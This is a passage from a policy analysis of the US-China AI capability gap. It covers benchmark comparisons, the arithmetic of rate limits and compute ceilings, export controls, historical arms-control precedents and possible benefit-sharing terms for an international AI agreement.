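Chip output suggests a far larger lead. McGuire estimated that China would produce about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. This understates what Chinese companies can use, because it leaves out the American chips they already own or rent abroad. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT is also slower than Nvidia's Rubin. It can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, while Rubin can do up to 50 quadrillion and moves data to and from memory about five times as fast.

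### Why the measures disagree

The choice of tests explains much of the difference between the estimates. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI found eight months because it added tests on which the model did much worse. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored between 96% and 100%. Strong models now do so well on such problems that the scores barely separate them. On CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

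CAISI combined its results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the model solves the task with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

and CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores together. On the scale it uses for reporting, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro came out at about 800 and GPT-5.5 at about 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times the odds. A US agency may have an interest in the answer, but CAISI committed itself to its tests before it saw any results.

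*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a similar pattern across a wider set of tests, with public tests understating the distance between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests can overstate it, because testers who want to keep their questions secret may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which may serve a degraded version. CAISI instead ran the models on its own cloud servers.

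A gap expressed as a percentage is harder to interpret than one expressed in months. DeepSeek's 81.1 on LiveBench is about 3% below Anthropic's 83.4, but if the scores are out of 100, DeepSeek's model lost 14% more marks than Anthropic's. A government can't work out from either percentage how long it would take to catch up.

Two estimates of the lag can differ even when both come from the same index. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap between open and closed models in May equals about seven months of progress, but Epoch measured a lag of four months. One likely reason is that the frontier advances in jumps. The first American model to match a Chinese model's score may have scored well above it, in which case measuring the lag from the American model's release makes it look short.

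A state can also reach a given level of capability soon after the leader and still be far behind the leader's best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that when GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June, an American model had reached that score 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best American model had scored 60. All these comparisons depend on what companies let outsiders test, so they may miss stronger models that either side keeps private.

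### Whether the gap is closing

China seems to have gained ground until the middle of 2026. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% in October.

Chinese models compare less well on the most difficult skills. In July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model than GLM-5.2, on a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a second test, the models had to turn known flaws in a web browser into working attacks. The best American models achieved the ability to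 run arbitrary code in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. China's best model had improved a good deal in a month, but American models had improved even more in the spring.

AISI had warned that its estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps two American models made in April. By October, the lag on Epoch AI's cyber index was 6 to 7 months, at the upper end of that range.

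The November scores from Artificial Analysis look even worse for China, but they aren't comparable with the June scores because the company had changed its tests in the preceding weeks. A journalist writing for Tom's Hardware estimates that tighter controls could widen the lag to nine months, but no test has measured this.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. But the gap in capability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index rose by about 7 points a year, half the later rate. A country that stayed seven months behind throughout would therefore have gone from trailing by about 4 points to trailing by about 8.

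The entrenchment objection to a rate limit holds only if the trailing state was catching up. On the evidence up to November, China was probably not catching up at the frontier, although it was on many easier tests. This weakens the objection, but one strong Chinese model release could change that assessment.

### A rate limit in numbers

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. For software engineering, scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts the doubling time of this length at about four months. At that rate, an eight-month lag is two doublings, or a factor of four. If the leader's best model can do a 16-hour task, the follower's can do a four-hour one.

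Now suppose a rate limit allows one doubling every eight months. If both sides slow to that pace, after eight months the leader can do 32-hour tasks and the follower 8-hour tasks, so the leader's tasks are still four times as long. The lag gradually doubles to 16 months, because the follower now needs 16 months to make the two doublings that the leader made in eight.

If only the leader slows down, the follower catches up. With a lag of $L$ months, an old doubling time of $d$, and new doubling times of $d_L$ for the leader and $d_F$ for the follower, it reaches parity after

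$$t = \frac{L/d}{1/d_F - 1/d_L}$$

months. With the follower still doubling every four months, that is 2 divided by 1/8, or 16 months, when both sides can do 64-hour tasks.

| Leader doubles every | Follower doubles every | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 months | Factor stays at four |
| 8 months | 4 months | Parity after 16 months |
| 8 months | 6 months | Parity after 48 months |
| 8 months | 10 months | Factor grows to eight after 40 months |

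The third case is more realistic than the second, because a slower leader gives the follower less to copy. A modest loss of speed triples the time to parity. In the fourth case, the follower has too few chips to advance even as fast as the limit allows. A shared limit would then restrain only the leader, and the gap would still widen, though more slowly than without a limit.

The factor of four is only an illustration, because the lag and the doubling time come from different measures. CAISI measured the eight-month lag on a mixture of mathematics, science, reasoning, programming and hacking, while the four-month doubling time describes software tasks. A model eight months behind on the mixture could be one doubling behind in task length, or three. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks but almost seven months behind on AISI's simulated network attack. With a four-month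 doubling time, those lags would be factors of 2 and about 3.4.

### What moves the gap under a ceiling

The earlier example capped capability itself. Negotiators may prefer to cap training computation, as in MIRI's draft, because inspectors can count chips. But developers can keep improving their models without using more computation.

Epoch AI's data include a rough natural experiment. DeepSeek trained the May 2025 version of R1 and V3.2 from that December with about the same computation, roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations each. The index score rose from 142.2 to 146.5 in six months. That is more than 8 points a year, over half the frontier's pace. However, the margins of error overlap, and DeepSeek may have learned from stronger models elsewhere, and there would be fewer such models under a worldwide ceiling.

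Judging by the same data, a follower can reach an earlier frontier with much less compute. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 after an estimated 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about an eleventh of that. Epoch labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative, but even if it is several times too high, a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have ruled out GPT-5 and allowed Kimi K2.5.

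A ceiling on computation would shift the race to methods. The leader would lose the advantage of larger training runs but keep its lead in chips for experiments. If the computation needed for a given result falls to a third each year, as MIRI's team assumes, a follower whose methods are eight months behind the leader's needs about twice as much computation to get the same result. That handicap would last as long as new methods took eight months to spread.

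The rule would also have to specify which computation counts. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates of how OpenAI and Anthropic, combined, use their computing power. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 67% in early 2024 and is projected to take 7% by late 2026. Post-training, which then improves the model's reasoning and behaviour, is projected to rise from about 5% to 55% over the same period. A ceiling on pre-training alone would then leave nearly all the leader's computing power unrestricted.

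Distillation would help a follower only up to the frozen level, because there would be no stronger model to copy. How quickly it helped would depend on the follower's access to the leading models. Anthropic reported in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). As Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder, Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta, a person familiar with the company said. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. The gap would close more slowly under a limit that let American companies block distillation than under one that required them to share their models.

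Open-weight models matter more to countries with no frontier developer. A government can keep running a model it has downloaded even if the developer later withdraws it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. In October 2026, its researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model half a year behind the frontier in hacking, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. If an agreement capped AI capabilities but allowed open releases, countries without a frontier developer would eventually get models at the capped level. If it banned open releases, they would have only the models that were already public.

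Under any limit, a state with more chips could still get more out of the same model. In AISI's simulated network attack, models generally completed more steps as they used more computing power, until they got stuck. Chinese models partly offset China's shortage of chips by being cheap. At advertised prices, a full attempt at the attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

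### Evidence on export controls

Chinese models have stayed within fourteen months of American ones despite the chip controls. The Business Times reports that Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence sees China's recent gains as a reason to question the controls. But those gains do not show how far China would have got with unlimited American chips. Qian argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and that abundant electricity cannot make up for it.

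The clearest sign of an effect came in November 2026, with the American rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers any data centre that gives such a company more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is roughly equal to 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, relies heavily on chips rented abroad. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that if Moonshot lost them all, it would expect the interval between major models to grow from six months to at least twelve. Its next flagship model could slip to around the middle of 2027.

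If each new model brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot's pace would halve. In the task-length example, Moonshot's task length would double every eight months while an unrestricted leader's doubled every four, so the gap, measured as a ratio, would double every eight months.

The Reuters report is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Its sources are anonymous, the delays at Moonshot are forecasts, and the rule had been in force for only about a week. Z.ai had already fallen behind schedule with GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Such blocking is a private form of input denial, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the chip rules.

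Chinese companies are also looking for substitutes. DeepSeek is adopting Huawei's chips and moving its software off Nvidia's programming platform, according to Tom's Hardware. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in late November and claims that a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. Ding warned of this substitution, although China began investing in chips before the controls.

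Export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, and the November rule may add several months to the delay. The evidence is too thin to tell whether the controls will have widened the gap or helped to close it by the early 2030s.

### Freeze, narrow or widen

These are the likely effects on the capability gap between the United States and China:

| Limit | Effect on the gap | Confidence |
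|---|---|---|
| Shared rate limit | Freezes the ratio; lengthens the lag in months | High, if both sides comply and China has enough chips to keep pace |
| Rate limit on the leader alone | Narrows | Fairly high on direction, low on speed |
| Ceiling on capability, slightly above the leader | Narrows | Fairly high, since China has stayed within fourteen months since 2023 |
| Ceiling on training computation | Probably narrows at first, then depends on methods | Low |
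| Status rule that holds China below the leader | Widens while the leader advances | High |
| Input denial | Probably widens for a year or two | Moderate; low after that |

Even if a ceiling closed the gap in test scores, China would be able to run far fewer copies of its models than the United States, unless the agreement also relaxed export controls or limited how many chips each side could use.

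Open-weight release could matter more to a country such as Brazil than which of these limits the two leading states chose, though a rate limit would make Brazil wait longer for each improvement.

Most of the measurements come from a time when people directed AI research and Chinese developers could learn from a stream of new American models. A shared limit would immediately change that supply of models. The United States and China could check the effect by running each other's best models on the same private tests before the limit began and every few months afterwards. These checks need not be slow, since the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 was published about a week after the model's release.

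## What has led trailing states to accept limits

Trailing states have signed limits before, sometimes after years of calling similar ones unfair. If better terms persuaded them, the drafters of an AI agreement could learn which terms to offer. But if they signed only once a limit no longer required them to give anything up, the entrenchment objection may be mostly a way to refuse limits until they catch up. Four cases, on battleships, nuclear missiles, nuclear tests and the ozone layer, provide some evidence for both explanations.

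### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building new battleships, and Japan could least afford to. Its navy took roughly a third of the national budget. The American economy was several times larger than Japan's, so the gap between the American and Japanese fleets would probably have widened if both countries had kept building.

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could keep 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan's naval planners had wanted 70% of the American total instead of 60%. They believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about one and a half times as strong as the defending fleet. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as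 strong as Japan's at 70%, just short of that margin, but 1.67 times as strong at 60%.

The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% because he thought Japan would do worse in a race. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their possessions in the western Pacific, so an American fleet fighting near Japan would have to operate from Hawaii, over 6,000 kilometres away. That made Japan safer without changing the ratio. The Americans had also opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 of their own large warships, half of them still under construction, which was more than they asked of anyone else. But they had read Tokyo's coded instructions and knew that Japan would settle for 60%, so they had no reason to offer more.

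Later Japanese leaders judged the ratio differently. Naval officers who saw it as a humiliation gained influence, especially after a conference in 1930 extended the limits to cruisers and other smaller ships. In 1934 Japan proposed a common upper limit for all the major navies, which would have let it build up to parity. The United States and Britain refused, and on 29 December Japan gave notice that it was ending the treaty. The treaty allowed any party to end it after about 14 years, with two years' notice and without giving a reason. Finke points out that one party's notice ended the treaty for everyone. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

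As Katō had feared, the open race then left Japan further behind the United States than the ratio had. In 1940 the US Congress approved a vast naval expansion, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944. That forecast was one of Japan's reasons for attacking when it did, which fits Fearon's account of why a declining state may fight early.

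### The Soviet Union and SALT I

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union, which had roughly a quarter as many intercontinental missiles, refused. It accepted a freeze on missile launchers eight years later, after it had built more of them than the United States had.

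The United States and the Soviet Union signed the freeze in Moscow in May 1972 as part of SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. For five years, neither side could have more missile launchers on land and in submarines than it had already built or begun to build. The limits were about 2,360 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States.

The United States trailed in launchers, having stopped adding them in 1967, and the Soviet Union trailed in warheads and long-range bombers. The United States had about twice as many strategic warheads because it had begun to put several on each missile, and the freeze did not cover bombers. The larger Soviet launcher total partly made up for weaker technology. American negotiators could accept that total because the United States had no plans to build more launchers, while the Soviet Union was still building them.

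The agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so the Soviet Union spent the next few years putting multiple warheads on its own missiles, many of which were larger than the American ones. The US Senate disliked the unequal limits and in 1972 asked for equal limits in any later treaty. The next treaty, signed in 1979, set equal limits, but the Senate never approved it.

### China's change of mind on nuclear treaties

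China joined the NPT in March 1992, after denouncing it as discriminatory since 1968, even though the treaty's text had not changed. China then had a few hundred warheads, while the United States and Russia had more than ten thousand each, but the treaty recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state and put no limit on its arsenal.

Many governments had shunned China since its army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a way to repair its standing without giving up much. France, the only other nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty, had announced in 1991 that it would join, so China would soon have been the only one outside it.

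The test ban was a bigger sacrifice for China. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests by the time it signed in September 1996, while the United States had carried out more than 1,000, and a ban would preserve the American lead in knowledge. China made the ban easier for itself to accept before it signed. It kept testing during the negotiations and finished its last series that July, probably to develop smaller warheads for mobile missiles. It also helped secure a rule that inspectors can enter a country only if 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council agree.

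The test ban still left China with far less test data than its rivals, so concern for its reputation probably mattered here too. Nearly every government wanted the treaty by then, and China would have shared the blame with India for wrecking it. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it. China says it has not tested since 1996, although Washington has accused it of small secret tests. China's arsenal has grown anyway, because a test ban does not limit how many warheads of an existing design a country can build.

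### The Montreal Protocol

The trailing states in the ozone negotiations had hardly begun to use chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals to be limited. In the mid-1980s Americans used over a kilogram per head each year, mostly in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, while people in China and India used a few hundredths of a kilogram at most. Both countries expected to put refrigerators in many millions of homes, and a limit would have made that more expensive.

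The 1987 Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries could wait ten years before making the same cuts, provided they used less than 0.3 kilograms per head. China and India still stayed out. In 1990 the parties added a fund to pay the extra costs of switching to substitutes, with $160 million for the first three years and $80 million more if China and India joined. Developing countries got half the seats on the committee that ran the fund. The parties recognised in the amended text that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on money and technology transfer. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

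This is the clearest of the four cases in which better terms changed a decision, because both countries turned down the first offer and accepted the second. They also had reason to accept because the parties were restricting trade in the chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and companies had found workable substitutes.

Developing countries had almost entirely stopped using CFCs by 2010. In 2018, scientists measuring the air reported new emissions of one banned CFC, and they later traced a large share of them to eastern China. The emissions then fell quickly. Scientists could not detect a secret AI training run by measuring the air.

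### Why these cases cannot prove a rule

The four cases include only limits that the trailing state accepted, but states have also refused limits. India rejected both the NPT and the test ban, the Soviet Union rejected the 1964 freeze, and China has refused three-way nuclear talks. To learn whether funds or grace periods make states sign, a researcher would need to examine every limit that a leading state has proposed, including those that never reached a draft. Finke's figures on withdrawal notice come from a study of 86 international agreements, but that study also includes only deals that governments concluded.

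The reasons for signing also differ too much to combine into one explanation. Katō expected Japan to lose a naval arms race. The Soviet Union had nearly caught up and was allowed more missile launchers than the United States. China gave up almost nothing by joining the NPT, and in the ozone case the leading states paid for trailing states to comply.

Japan's decision supports McGuire's view that a wide gap makes a trailing state keener on limits, but the Soviet decision does not. Katō did not think Japan could catch up, while Soviet leaders in 1964 thought, correctly, that they could. The acceptance condition given earlier depends on the chance of parity, which a wide gap lowers only if the trailing state sees no way to close it.

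Trailing states' objections are sometimes sincere. China and India, for example, joined the ozone treaty once it met much of their complaint. But a state's stated objection is a poor guide to what will satisfy it, since China joined the NPT with every unequal clause still in place.

None of these governments signed when it expected to catch up soon and thought the limit would prevent that. This could be a coincidence, since the pattern comes from only four selected cases. If it is not, China is the hardest state to persuade, and the better terms suggested for an AI agreement will have to change what China expects to lose.

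### The terms on offer for AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things a leading state could share: the resources for building AI (such as compute), access to finished systems, and money. The leading state could reserve any of them for countries that join a safety agreement. Negotiators could also change the limit itself by setting higher ceilings for trailing states, adding expiry and review dates, or binding the leader first.

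The table gives a rough judgement of how far each term would meet the objections of the different trailing states.

| Term | Close rival | Middle power | Country without a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared compute | Far, if it controls the chips | Far | Partly, where power and skilled staff exist |
| Model access | Hardly | Partly | Far |
| Finance | Hardly | Partly | Far |
| Higher ceiling for those behind | Far | Partly | Hardly |
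| Expiry and review dates | Far | Far | Partly |
| Leader bound first | Far | Partly | Hardly |

China already has good models and plenty of money, but it is short of chips. The most valuable thing the United States could offer is therefore an end to its chip controls, which Washington has kept out of the talks. American models would be worth less to China, and Washington would not offer them either. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, calls Chinese access to the latest models "politically radioactive".

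Middle powers have more to gain from access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use the company's Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. By July 2026 it had grown to 150 organisations, none of them Chinese, in 15 countries. A middle power in such a programme gets protection it could not build itself.

Price can keep poor countries from using AI. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month in early 2025, or about 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices were falling fast, and free open-weight models were already close to the frontier, so market forces might spread many of the benefits without any agreement. But cheaper models would not help the roughly one-third of the world's people who lacked reliable internet access. Money is more flexible than access to AI, since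 a government can spend it on power lines or teachers first.

The leading state could also penalise countries that stay out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal for an international organisation that would certify whether countries meet shared AI standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The Montreal Protocol used similar trade restrictions alongside its fund. A country without an AI industry would have little choice but to join. This may produce more signatures, but it would do little to address the country's complaint that others write the rules.

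### Whether the leader would deliver

A trailing state has good reason to doubt promises of money. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN's longstanding target for foreign aid in 2023. Companies' promises can weaken too. OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns, and profits above the cap were to go to a non-profit. By early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop that structure to attract investment.

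The leader can withdraw access to models even faster. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. A foreign hospital that relied on Fable would have lost it within days. Washington later lifted the restriction on Fable but not the one on the more capable Mythos 5.

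The leader can also attach conditions that keep a country dependent. Dennis and colleagues describe a provider that forbids recipients from developing competing models or requires them to use its cloud service. They also warn that if a state plans around promised benefits and the leader then withdraws them, the state may end up more vulnerable than if it had never received any.

Payment in advance would help, as would a committee like the ozone fund's, which has equal numbers of donors and recipients. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects its two-member council to grow to include states with significant power or leverage over AI. That might give Japan or Britain a say, but probably not Laos.

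### Changing the limit itself

A higher ceiling would address China's objection more directly than compensation. An agreement modeled on the Montreal Protocol would bind the leader at once and let trailing states continue for a fixed period, up to a set level. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. A grace period of about a year might therefore be enough for China, but a middle power would need longer. A country that could not train a frontier model within ten years would gain nothing from this arrangement.

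A bargain modeled on SALT I could give each side a larger allowance where it is weaker. Chinese chips are slower than American ones, so the agreement could let China use more of them for permitted work. The allowance would need regular adjustment, because a fixed one would become an advantage for China as its chips improved. The Soviet Union gained in the same way when it put more warheads on its larger missiles.

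The leader would worry that the follower would keep advancing after the leader had stopped. To address this, the agreement could end the leader's obligation automatically if the follower passed the common level. The follower would also have to admit inspectors before the leader stopped. Even so, a leader that accepted these terms would be deliberately giving up its lead in capability, which the US government currently says it will not do.

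Expiry dates require a smaller concession from the leader. Finke recommends a five-year limit. If the parties could not agree by then on conditions for relaxing it, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. The proposal assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. Five years is a long time for a rival to stay that far behind, but it is much shorter than the decades that MIRI's halt could last.

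An expiry date has drawbacks. Finke points out that developers who expect the limit to lapse could spend the final months preparing to expand. That would most benefit the state with more chips and data centres. The arrangement would also work only if both sides still wanted it when the limit expired. The United States and Russia extended their last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons for five years just before it ran out, but Russia suspended its participation before the extension ended, and the treaty has now expired.

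### When sharing spreads the danger

Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries helped poorer ones adopt substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, so every transfer made the problem smaller. An advanced AI model, however, may be what a limit is meant to control. If the leading state shares the model, or the means to build one, more people can misuse it and more laboratories can lose control of it.

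Suppose that each developer at the permitted level has a probability $q$ of causing a serious accident in a given year, independently of the others. With $n$ developers, the probability of at least one accident is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 2%, doubling the number of developers from three to six nearly doubles the combined risk, from 5.9% to 11.4%.

The earlier payoff example shows how this could undo a bargain. A state with a 70% chance of parity and a 5% risk of catastrophe valued racing at 0.65 and a frozen gap at 0.6. Benefits worth 0.1 would raise the value of the limit to 0.7, which is 0.05 more than racing. That margin would disappear if sharing the benefits added about two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

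Dennis and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a leader that shares technology narrows the gap and so encourages a trailing state to enter a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. A working limit would prevent this, since nobody could race. The danger would return if the limit expired or collapsed, because sharing would have left more states close to the frontier.

Some benefits carry little of this risk. The leader could share medical or agricultural applications, or tools that help countries defend their networks. The United States set a precedent for sharing such things with a rival by giving China data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. Money is also fairly safe to give, although a government could spend it on chips.

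The transfers that are safest for the leader tend to give the recipient the weakest guarantee of continued access. Remote access lets the leader watch for misuse and cut off an abuser, but it also lets the leader cut off a government that displeases it. Chips on the recipient's territory avoid that problem but could contribute to a secret training programme. Chips that could run permitted models but not carry out large training runs would ease the conflict if both sides trusted the hardware.

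*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) observes that the rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how the benefits of AI spread. Each country has a reason to favour its friends, even where another country would pose less risk or need the help more.

Different states would need different offers to accept a limit. A country without a frontier developer wants things that the leader can mostly share safely, while a close rival wants chips and the freedom to catch up, which the leader most fears giving away. Getting a hundred poor countries to agree would therefore be easier than satisfying China, but their agreement alone would not slow China down.

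### What China has accepted on AI

China and the United States have reached three understandings on AI, and none of them gave China chips, money or model access. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that this was not a formal agreement. In their account, each government had its own reasons for the policy and would have kept to it whatever the other did, so the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it.

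The two governments put the second understanding in writing after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. It created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

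In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo suggests one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first need laws or rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents to them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. McGuire thought these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

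The third understanding came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the accounts of it differ. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Trump spoke more broadly of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), and told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations. He also said that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

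The Chinese account is more general. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz. VOA found no mention of the military understanding in any written statement from the talks. Bessent is therefore the main source for it, although nothing in the Chinese account contradicts him.

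Even as Bessent describes it, the understanding leaves most questions open, including whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. According to TechRadar's *Trump et Xi Jinping s'accordent pour empêcher l'IA de prendre seule*, neither government has explained how the principle would work or how anyone would check compliance.

None of the three understandings limits capability. The 2024 statement and the Shenzhen understanding concern who makes certain military decisions, and the incident channel concerns information. China and the United States could each train a model of any size without breaking any of them. Bessent made the same point in an interview reported by The Straits Times, when he said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He also insisted that the United States had to stay ahead and said that limits on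 China's access to chips would continue.

These understandings are therefore weak evidence about whether China would accept a ceiling or a rate limit. They show that China will agree to restraint that leaves its relative position unchanged, as it did when it joined the NPT. In Shenzhen, Xi also promised more cooperation on AI despite the new American chip rule.

The United States and China appear to have reached no further agreement by early December. CNA reports that the White House meeting on 3 December about the administration's accord involved only American companies. The Straits Times expects Trump and Xi to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, where they may discuss AI again.
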